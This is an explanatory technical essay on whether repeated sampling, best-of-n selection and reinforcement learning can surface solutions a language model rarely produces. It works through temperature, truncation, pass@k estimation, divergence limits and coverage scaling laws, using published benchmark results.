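# Whether search over language-model proposals can find solutions the model rarely samples

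## What it means for a solution to be rare under a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It usually picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Many current systems use this variation to search for solutions. They request hundreds or thousands of full or partial answers to one problem, check each one, and keep whatever scores best. The check may be a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model. It is disputed whether such a search only makes the model's better answers appear more reliably, or whether it finds solutions that the model would practically never write on its own.

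One puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once with ordinary arithmetic. The solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), because the bracket equals one third and 8 divided by one third is 24. Suppose a hypothetical small model gets this right in one sample out of a million, where a sample is one complete answer. Someone who asks it a hundred times will conclude that it can't solve the puzzle, but asking three million times and checking the arithmetic gives about a 95% chance of finding the solution. Whether that search found something beyond the model or just waited for something the model does depends on what "beyond" means.

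### From scores to probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. For a token v with score s(v):

P(v) = exp(s(v)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u)/τ), with the sum running over all tokens u

The number τ is the temperature, which the user sets. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. Putting those scores through the formula at three temperatures gives:

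| Temperature | Token a (score 3) | Token b (score 2) | Token c (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Lowering the sampling temperature τ shifts probability toward the most likely token, and raising it makes the distribution more even. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) prove that the most likely token's probability approaches 1 as τ approaches zero, and that all tokens become equally likely as τ grows without bound.

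After picking a token, the model appends it, computes new scores from the longer text, and repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the answer. The probability of the whole text is therefore the product P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × and so on. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. A thousand-token answer in which every token had a 99% chance would come out about once in 23,000 samples.

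Temperature acts on individual tokens, so sampling at a low temperature is not the same as sharpening the distribution over complete answers, as Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling*. For example, a model might produce the two-token answer *ab* with probability 44% and *ba* and *bb* with 28% each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one would raise *ab* to 55%. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares and rescales the probabilities at each token. Because 56% of answers start with *b*, this makes *b* more likely as the first token, and *ab*, originally the most likely answer, falls to 38%.

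The chance of sampling a given solution depends unpredictably on the settings. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, report a case from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Qwen3-4B had to count the zeros of sin(7π sin 5x) between 0 and 2π, and succeeded in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and none of 1,024 at 0.9. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the true rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 samples would still contain no success about 13% of the time. Their comparison using equal numbers of samples is slightly stronger evidence. Spreading about 13,000 samples per problem over temperatures from 0 to 1.2 solved two more of the thirty AIME problems than drawing them all at one temperature.

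### One exact text, or any text that works

The product above is the probability of one exact string of tokens, but a solution rarely has to be an exact string. "8/(3-8/3)" solves the puzzle, and so does the same expression with spaces in it, or a page of false starts that ends with the right answer. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) raised this problem for multiple-choice questions, where many strings can express one option. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that a wrong option can have the most likely single string even when the right answer has more total probability across all its wordings. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) addresses this by grouping outputs that mean the same thing and adding up their probabilities.

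For a problem with a checkable solution, rarity depends on the total probability of all the texts that solve it. This total is the success probability, p, the chance that one independent sample, drawn with a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, solves the problem. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity and includes temperature and any other sampling rule in the definition.

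Their measurements also allow a rough estimate of how much p can differ from the probability of one text. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly in 85% of samples. Its answers averaged 5,700 tokens, and its uncertainty about the next token (the entropy) averaged 0.42 nats. Multiplying the two gives a probability of around one in 10^1,000 for the exact text of a typical answer. This estimate is too low because the samples were drawn at temperature 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, but the true probability would still have hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. The model would therefore almost never produce the same text twice, even though most of its answers are correct. So a tiny probability for one text doesn't mean the problem is hard. From here on, a rare solution means a small p.

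How rare a solution is also depends on what counts as a solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. When Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe raised their budget from 1,024 to 13,312 samples per problem, correct final numbers began to appear for problems that had none before. They had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with human solutions, and the new successes turned out to be lucky guesses. On those problems, p was well above zero for writing the right number but may have been far smaller for deriving it.

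### Almost everything is reachable, at a price

The exponential function never returns zero. A token's softmax probability can be zero only if its score is minus infinity, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* points out, and one result is that even gibberish gets some probability. Multiply finitely many positive numbers and the product is positive. It follows that every text short enough for the model's output limit has some chance of appearing, and that p is above zero for every problem with a solution of that length. (Computers round, so a small enough probability can become zero in practice, but nothing of interest hangs on that.)

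In principle, a search can therefore nearly always reach a given solution, however the search works. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) likewise note that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence some probability would solve every benchmark problem at least once. They add that this is only useful if it happens within a feasible sampling budget.

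A solution with probability p takes 1/p independent samples to find, on average. The softmax argument applies equally to solutions with very different waiting times. At a thousand samples a second, a solution with p = 10^-6, like the one to the 24 puzzle, takes about 17 minutes, one with p = 10^-10 takes four months, and one with p = 10^-20 takes three billion years.

Real experiments use sample budgets at the low end of this scale. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, and *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) went up to 32,768. Even the larger budget would have about a 3% chance of including the solution to the 24 puzzle. Such budgets can still help considerably. On CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, Brown and colleagues found that the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one sample each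 and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the older Pythia family solved none with 10,000 samples per problem, even though their p was positive on every problem.

A count of zero also gives only an upper bound on the success probability p. Wu, Xuan and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 independent samples all fail, one can be 95% confident that p is below 0.037%, or about one in 2,700. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of 10^-10 and 10^-20, which an ordinary number of samples cannot distinguish because all of them would fail in either case. A report that a model "cannot" solve a problem nearly always means that it did not solve it within some sampling budget, and the report should state that budget.

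### Where the probability really is zero

There is one common exception. Many samplers cut off the unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95 (this "p" has nothing to do with the success probability). *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the general form. If A is the set of tokens kept at a given position and Z their total probability, then

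P_trunc(v) = P(v)/Z if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

In the three-token example at temperature 1, tokens a and b together have 96.5% of the probability. Top-k with k = 2 and top-p with a threshold of 0.95 both discard c. The probability of a then rises to 73% and that of b to 27%, and c can never be sampled in that position.

The rule removes at most 5% of the probability at each token, but the losses compound. If it removed the full 5% at each of a hundred positions, the surviving texts would have held only 0.6% of the original probability. Much of the removed text is junk, which is the reason for truncating, and p may well rise as a result. Some good answers can be lost too. In the 24 puzzle, a model that favors whole-number steps might rank the bracket after "8 ÷" so low that the sampler drops it, which removes every text that opens with "8 ÷ (". A text that starts from the inside, with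 "3 − 8 ÷ 3 is one third", may survive. For p to be zero, every correct text has to contain at least one token that the sampler excludes at that point.

Even then, the zero probability is specific to one prompt and one group of settings. Turning off truncation or changing the prompt can let the model sample the excluded tokens again.

### Three senses of "genuinely new"

People who argue about whether search finds anything new often mean different things by "new". They may mean that the sampler has exactly zero probability of producing the solution, that the solution is possible but too rare to appear in any practical number of independent samples, or that nobody already knows it, even from unpublished work.

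A solution's rarity under a model is different from its novelty to people. The answer to the 24 puzzle is well known, yet its probability under the imagined model is one in a million. If a model is good at arithmetic and is asked to multiply two random twenty-digit numbers, its first sample will probably contain a product that nobody has ever written down, without any search. A strict top-k rule can make an everyday phrase impossible to sample. A theorem that surprises mathematicians might always have had a p of 20%, on a question nobody had thought to ask.

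Most of the evidence is about rarity. Benchmarks such as MATH500 and AIME can measure whether a solution that almost never appears in independent samples appears more often, or with less compute, under search. They cannot show that a search found something unknown to people, because their problems have known answers. They also seldom involve solutions that are strictly impossible for the model to sample, since a solution seldom has exactly zero probability unless sampling is truncated.

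### The parts of a wrapper

The wrapper is the program that runs the search around a model. It has three parts. The proposing model is the language model whose samples serve as candidates. The evaluator scores those candidates. An outcome evaluator scores finished answers, and a step evaluator scores partial ones. The third part is a rule for choosing whether to draw again, extend a promising fragment, keep a candidate for later, or stop and return it.

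For the 24 puzzle, the evaluator can be a few lines of code that check whether the expression uses 3, 3, 8 and 8 and equals 24. The simplest search rule, used by Brown and colleagues, is to sample many complete answers independently and have the evaluator choose among them. More elaborate rules work on partial answers. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) have the model propose short continuations, or "thoughts", and always extend the partial answer with the smallest ratio of depth to probability. They build on the earlier Tree of Thoughts method, which makes extra model calls to score partial answers. Their method avoids these calls by ranking partial answers with the probabilities the model already computed when proposing them.

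If a wrapper can only return solutions its model already writes fairly often, it is no more competent than the model and will fail on goals for which the model rarely writes anything useful. If it can reliably find solutions with a very small p using far fewer than 1/p samples, there is a better case for calling it a general-purpose optimizer, roughly a system that finds good solutions to whatever goal it is given.

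## Sampling many whole answers and keeping the best

Sampling whole answers independently is a weak form of search because no attempt influences any other. The same independence makes it easy to calculate how likely the wrapper is to find a rare solution, which gives a baseline that more elaborate searches have to beat.

### The chance of at least one success

Take a single problem with success probability p. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. Because the samples are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is the remainder:

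pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has probability p of solving the problem, the chance that at least one of k independent samples solves it is almost exactly k × p as long as k is much smaller than 1/p. In that range, doubling the samples doubles the chance. The gains then shrink, and when k equals 1/p the chance is about 63%, not the 100% that k × p would give.

The imagined model that solves the 24 puzzle once in a million samples would succeed in about 1% of runs of 10,000 samples. It would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of success, since the probability that all k samples fail, (1 − 10^-6)^k, is then one half.

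Researchers usually average pass@k over all the problems in a benchmark. This average is the expected coverage with k samples per problem, where coverage is the share of problems that at least one sample solves.

### Estimating it from a finite run

Nobody knows p in advance. The obvious approach is to draw n samples, count the c successes, and put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, point out that this estimate is biased. They use another one:

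estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sample batches from the n samples that contain no success. Any one batch chosen in advance consists of k independent samples, so the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. The expected share of failed batches is therefore also (1 − p)^k, so the estimator is right on average.

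Chen and colleagues show a problem on which Codex succeeded with a probability of 0.005, so its true pass@100 is about 39%. If many people each drew 200 samples and estimated p as c/n, their pass@100 estimates would average only 33%, while the unbiased estimates would average 39%. The c/n average is too low because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Each person's unbiased estimate would still be 0%, 50% or 75% after zero, one or two successes.

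Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of the 164 handwritten Python problems in their HumanEval benchmark. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature depended on the number of samples, k. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100, because varied samples help when only one has to be right. A curve that uses the best temperature at each k therefore mixes different values of p, the chance that a single sample is correct, for the same problem.

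The estimator has two weaknesses that matter for rare solutions. It is undefined when k is larger than n, so it cannot extrapolate. It is also nearly useless for a single problem with a tiny p. With 10,000 samples per run on the 24 puzzle, the estimate of pass@10,000 is 0% in 99 runs out of 100 and 100% in the other. These estimates average 1%, the correct value, but no single run produces that value. Averaging over a large benchmark helps because errors on different problems partly cancel.

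### No answer becomes more than n times likelier

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k sampled answers is correct, but a working system has to return one answer. In best-of-n sampling, the wrapper draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

Write π(y) for the probability that a single sample is the answer y. The wrapper can return y only if y is among the n samples, so

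P(best-of-n returns y) ≤ 1 − (1 − π(y))^n ≤ n × π(y)

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Dividing by π(y) shows that the density ratio for best-of-n, which is how many times as likely an answer is under the search as under one sample from the proposing model, is at most n for every answer.

The limit applies even with a perfect evaluator, a vote or a human judge, as long as the wrapper returns one of the n samples, because the proof doesn't depend on how that sample is chosen. The argument also works for a group of answers. If the group contains all the correct answers, and p is the probability that a single sample is correct, the chance of returning a correct answer is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is pass@n. A perfect evaluator reaches exactly this value, and a worse one gives a lower chance.

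*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer y when no two answers have the same score. If F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower, that probability is F(y)^n − G(y)^n. When every answer is improbable, F and G are almost equal, and best-of-n returns y about n × F(y)^(n−1) times as often as a single sample does. The factor n reflects the n chances to draw y, and F(y)^(n−1) is approximately the chance that the other n − 1 samples all score lower.

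With a hundred samples, an answer at the very top of the ranking becomes 100 times likelier, and one at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times likelier. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 340 times *less* likely. Only the top 4.5% or so gain anything. Best-of-n is therefore reweighting in a strict sense, since it changes how often the wrapper returns the model's existing answers and leaves the source of candidates alone. (Quantilizers, a proposed kind of cautious AI system, depend on a similar cap.)

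### The same limit in bits

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far the distribution of a search's answers is from that of the model proposing them. It averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the answers the search returns. Since no ratio exceeds n, the divergence cannot exceed log n.

A closer calculation lowers this a little. Let u be the fraction of samples that the returned answer beats. If no answer has more than a negligible probability, its density ratio is n × u^(n−1), whose logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n samples, log u averages −1/n. The divergence is then

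log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers on training models from human preferences used it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples the wrapper draws, it can at most return the better output every time, which doubles that output's probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 in natural units, while the formula gives 5.9 at a thousand samples and keeps growing with more.

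They also show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is usually nearly right for long texts, because exact repeats are so rare that δ is very small.

A pass/fail check behaves more like the two-output example, however long the texts are. It treats all correct answers equally, so sampling can raise their probability as a group by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct. If the model solves a problem half the time, even a billion samples can at most double the probability of a correct answer.

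Taking logarithms to base 2 expresses the limit in bits. A million samples provide at most 19.9 bits, about as much as guessing twenty coin flips correctly, and each further bit requires twice as many samples. (The tighter bound on the average is 18.5 bits.) A solution with p = 10^-20 needs about 66 bits. By the earlier estimate, a typical DeepSeek answer on MATH500 contains some 3,500 bits of random choices in the text. The model's own sampling determines nearly all of them, and a search over a million samples can determine about twenty more. Those twenty may still be enough if they separate a correct answer from a wrong one.

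Beirami and colleagues mostly treat a small divergence as desirable because it suggests that a model has kept its other abilities, but someone looking for rare solutions wants a large one. Their paper also shows that the best of n samples beats one fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. With n + 1 independent draws and no ties, the fresh one is the best with probability 1/(n + 1). Going from 100 samples to 1,000 therefore raises the win rate only from 99.0% to 99.9%. If the scores come from a faulty reward model, a model trained to rate answers, the winners may just be the answers it overrates.

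### What repeated sampling achieved in 2024

Brown and colleagues ran the best-known test of the method on five sets of problems. Two were sets of 128 mathematical word problems, one from GSM8K, which is at grade-school level, and one from the harder MATH. The third had 130 problems requiring formal proofs in the language Lean, and the fourth was CodeContests. For these four sets, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

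The fifth was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software. Each sample was a whole session in which the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct read and edited a code repository, with a limit of 250 sessions per fault.

Coverage rose with the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude for most tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% in a single attempt. Small models improved too. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

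Repeated sampling from a cheap model could also save money, but only if its p was not too much lower than that of a more expensive model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. For the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama covered more of GSM8K, MATH and the Lean problems than the larger Llama did, but the larger model nearly always covered more of CodeContests.

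For software and proofs, the tests or the proof checker can identify a correct sample, at least in principle. The word problems had no such check, so Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three stopped improving at around 100 samples. On MATH, the smaller Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

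As the number of samples grows, majority voting settles on the model's most common final answer. Drawing more samples therefore makes it more certain that a correct answer appearing only once in a thousand samples will lose the vote.

However, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama's GSM8K solutions that ended in the right number and found the reasoning sound in more than 90%. On problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. A better evaluator would therefore have had sound solutions to choose from.

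Automatic tests also had faults. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. Repeated sampling makes this worse because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong answer to pass by luck. Some tests also rejected correct answers. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems with known Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

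These scores are now out of date. SWE-bench describes Lite as a set of 300 faults chosen to make testing cheaper, and Verified as a different set of 500 filtered by human reviewers. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on Verified as of September 1, 2026, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

Even those high scores are hard to interpret. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A model that scores 97% on all 500 problems leaves only 15 unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones, unless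 someone repaired the tests first.

Memorization is one likely reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or problem details from the benchmark. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but estimates a much lower error rate of 5–10%. Whatever the error rate, a memorized fix is not rare among a model's samples, so finding it is poor evidence that search can find solutions the model rarely samples.

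### Why average coverage rises so slowly

In Brown and colleagues' SWE-bench experiment, the DeepSeek model's chance of success must have varied widely from problem to problem. If it had been 15.9% on every problem, the chance of failing 250 times in a row would have been about 10^-19, and coverage under the pass@k formula would have been practically 100% instead of the 56% they measured.

On any one problem, the chance that all k samples fail falls exponentially with k, roughly as e^(−pk), where p is the chance that a single sample succeeds. The average over a benchmark often falls much more slowly, as a power law, which means that multiplying k by ten always divides the share of unsolved problems by about the same number. This happens because the easy problems are solved early and the hard ones remain.

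In a hypothetical benchmark that illustrates the effect, half the problems have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on without end.

| Samples per problem | Chance of failure on one problem with p = 0.01 | Unsolved share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 8% |

The single problem is almost certain to be solved after a thousand samples, but the benchmark's unsolved share only halves with each tenfold increase in the budget. This is because each increase makes the next, smaller group of problems likely to be solved.

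Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove the general rule. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across the benchmark, meaning how thickly problems cluster around each value of p. If f(p) is close to A × p^(b−1) for p near zero, then for large k

average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−pk) × A × p^(b−1) dp = A × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. Problems with p well above 1/k are nearly all solved by then, so the ones that remain come almost entirely from the region near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions. A power law with exponent b can arise only if the density near zero has this shape. (They state both results for the negative logarithm of average pass@k, which is nearly equal to average failure once failure is small.) The made-up benchmark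 has b of about 0.3.

They checked this against Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and against data on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse). Individual problems followed exponential curves and the averages mostly followed power laws. The exponential curves are weaker evidence than they look, because the usual estimator computes a problem's entire curve from just c and n, so the curve could hardly have had another shape. Llama 3 8B, an exception to the power laws, provides stronger evidence. Attacks on it succeeded on all 159 prompts within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts with success rates near zero, and the average failure rate fell faster than a power law, as predicted.

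Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already fitted Brown and colleagues' coverage curves with a similar account and found exponents of around 0.35. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many samples. Levi fitted the curves about as well by assuming that successive attempts are correlated, so a good fit does not establish the cause. But Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently from a fixed prompt, which makes correlation between attempts at the same problem unlikely, so differences in difficulty are the better explanation.

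The exponent for a given benchmark can vary between models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the power law on HumanEval became steeper with more training computation. In Schaeffer and colleagues' terms, b rose and fewer problems had a success rate close to zero. If that pattern holds elsewhere, extra samples reduce the unsolved share faster for models trained with more computation.

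### Predicting large budgets from small ones

If the distribution of p determines the curve, a modest number of samples might be enough to predict the results of a much larger number. But the common shortcut of plotting pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line through the points can be badly wrong. For example, a benchmark's unsolved share after k samples might be 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The second term is only a tenth of the total at one sample but nearly all of it at a thousand. The unsolved share drops from 100% at one sample to 17% at ten, and a line through those two points predicts 0.5% at a thousand samples, when the true value is 5%.

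Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution of p instead. With n samples, they cannot distinguish between values of p far below 1/n, but they can count the problems with no successes. They choose a distribution that puts that share of problems in the lowest range. In tests on synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of line fitting or, equivalently, needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples for the same accuracy.

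Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), several of whom also co-wrote Schaeffer's paper, argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this method estimates p near zero for too many problems and so underestimates pass@k. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They also give each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. This avoids wasting samples on easy problems, which help little in predicting pass@k at large k.

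Their predictions for large k used a total of 10,000 samples across a benchmark of 100 to 200 problems. These predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the values measured with 10,000 samples on *each* problem. Line fitting often predicted pass rates above 100%.

These are real savings, but the method assumes every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude searches that learn from earlier attempts. They could not check any success probability below about one in 10,000, because their reference data stopped there.

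### What lies behind the unsolved problems

That last limit is serious for the study of rare solutions. A run of failures cannot distinguish a tiny p from a far smaller one, and coverage curves have the same problem. Up to 10,000 samples, the curve looks practically the same whether the unsolved problems have p = 10^-6, which a large search could reach, or p = 10^-12, which is out of reach.

A fitted curve can hide the possibility that the model never solves some problems. Kazdan and colleagues use a beta distribution, which gives no share of problems a success rate of exactly zero, so their predicted coverage approaches 100% as k grows, whatever the data. Levi's formula multiplies the curve by a ceiling, which allows for a group of problems that the model never solves. Both can fit well over the range of k measured so far, but they differ on the disputed problems, which the model may never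 solve.

Some of those problems may have no solution that the grader would accept. When Brown and colleagues gave the larger Llama 10,000 attempts at each GSM8K problem, it failed only on the one with the wrong answer key. OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty problems can even be the majority of those a strong model keeps failing. These problems cluster near p = 0 and can make it look as if the model's remaining failures are a long tail of problems with rare solutions. Checking that the grader accepts a known solution is therefore useful before drawing a million samples for an unsolved problem.

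### When guessing counts as solving

Errors in the other direction grow with k, because more samples mean more lucky guesses like those on AIME.

With enough samples, random guessing can produce a high pass@k on problems with a limited set of possible answers. *BEYOND PASS@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The test answers in one set of probability problems take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% on this set with 8,192 samples, but random guessing among those 30 values, without reading the questions, would reach 97% with a hundred guesses. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, random guessing would score 63% with a thousand samples.

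So a high pass@k on such problems does not show that the model can work out the answers. Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring how reliably it gets them right. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems the model solves with a probability of at least τ. At a low τ, this includes problems the model solves only occasionally, so it measures breadth. Raising τ limits it to problems the model solves dependably, which measures depth.

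Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten samples per problem, the first model's pass@k is 99.9% and the second's is still 50%. If a problem counts as covered only when a model solves it at least 80% of the time (τ = 0.8), the second model ranks higher, because it covers half the problems and the first covers none.

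Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, with the integral running from 0 to 1

If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This equals the area under k(1 − τ)^(k−1) between 0 and p, so each problem adds to pass@k the total weight of the success-rate thresholds τ it clears. At k = 1, all thresholds count equally. As k grows, the weight moves toward zero, with an average threshold of 1/(k + 1). At k = 10,000, pass@k mostly measures whether problems clear a success rate of around one in 10,000, which lucky guesses can easily do.

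On five kinds of OMEGA problems that were harder than or different from the training examples, the Qwen model covered 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. Dragoi and colleagues trained versions of the model further by reinforcement learning, and the best of these covered 33.6% and 23.3%. This difference is relevant to the dispute over what such training adds.

Cover@τ still checks only the final answer, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge. Its threshold therefore has to be well above the rate of lucky guesses. With 30 equally likely answers, random guessing succeeds 3.3% of the time, which exceeds a threshold of 2.5%.

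A more basic problem is that Cover@τ measures how far to trust a single answer rather than what a search can find. A problem with p = 10^-6 counts as a failure at any practical threshold, yet a search can solve it with a reliable proof checker and a few million samples. To measure what a search can find, it is better to use problems whose solutions can't be guessed, because even one success in a million samples is then meaningful. Examples include formal proofs, programs with thorough tests, and the 24 puzzle when the answer must be the full expression instead of just a number.

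## What pass@k curves show about models before and after reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards both sample answers from a model and check them. Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful answers more likely. It repeats this process hundreds or thousands of times, so it is a demanding test of what selection can do. If this much selection never led to solutions beyond the reach of the base model (the model before this training), there would be little reason to expect more from a wrapper that only selects.

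The training depends on successes turning up by chance. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, draws a group of answers to each question and scores each one as

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of eight answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the question contributes nothing to the update. On the 24 puzzle, where p is one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight would contain a success.

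### What pure selection would do

In the *Invisible Leash* paper, Wu and colleagues work out an ideal case for a single question. Suppose training raises the success probability p to some target and otherwise changes the base model's distribution as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. Only one distribution does this. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor:

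e^β / (1 − p + p × e^β)

The number β is positive and grows with the target. Favoring some correct answers over others would add divergence without adding reward, so the proportions among correct answers stay the same.

This is reweighting, and it multiplies p by at most 1/p, the same limit as for best-of-n with a pass/fail check. That limit is very high when p is tiny. On the 24 puzzle, for example, setting e^β to one million would raise p from 10^-6 to about one half. Reweighting alone can therefore make a very rare solution common in principle, but in practice the training has to sample the solution before it can reinforce it.

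In the ideal case, p never falls on any question, so pass@k also never falls at any k. Real training uses a limited number of samples and one set of weights for all questions, so an update that helps with one question can help or harm another.

### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning lowered pass@k at large k. They compared base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six mathematics benchmarks, and also tested programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher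 than its trained version at k = 128.

They also followed one training run, which used GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and held back another 821 for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
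| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by only about three points and pass@256 fell by more than four. Most of the later improvement in pass@1 was therefore specific to the training problems, and the model solved fewer of the held-out problems when given 256 attempts at each.

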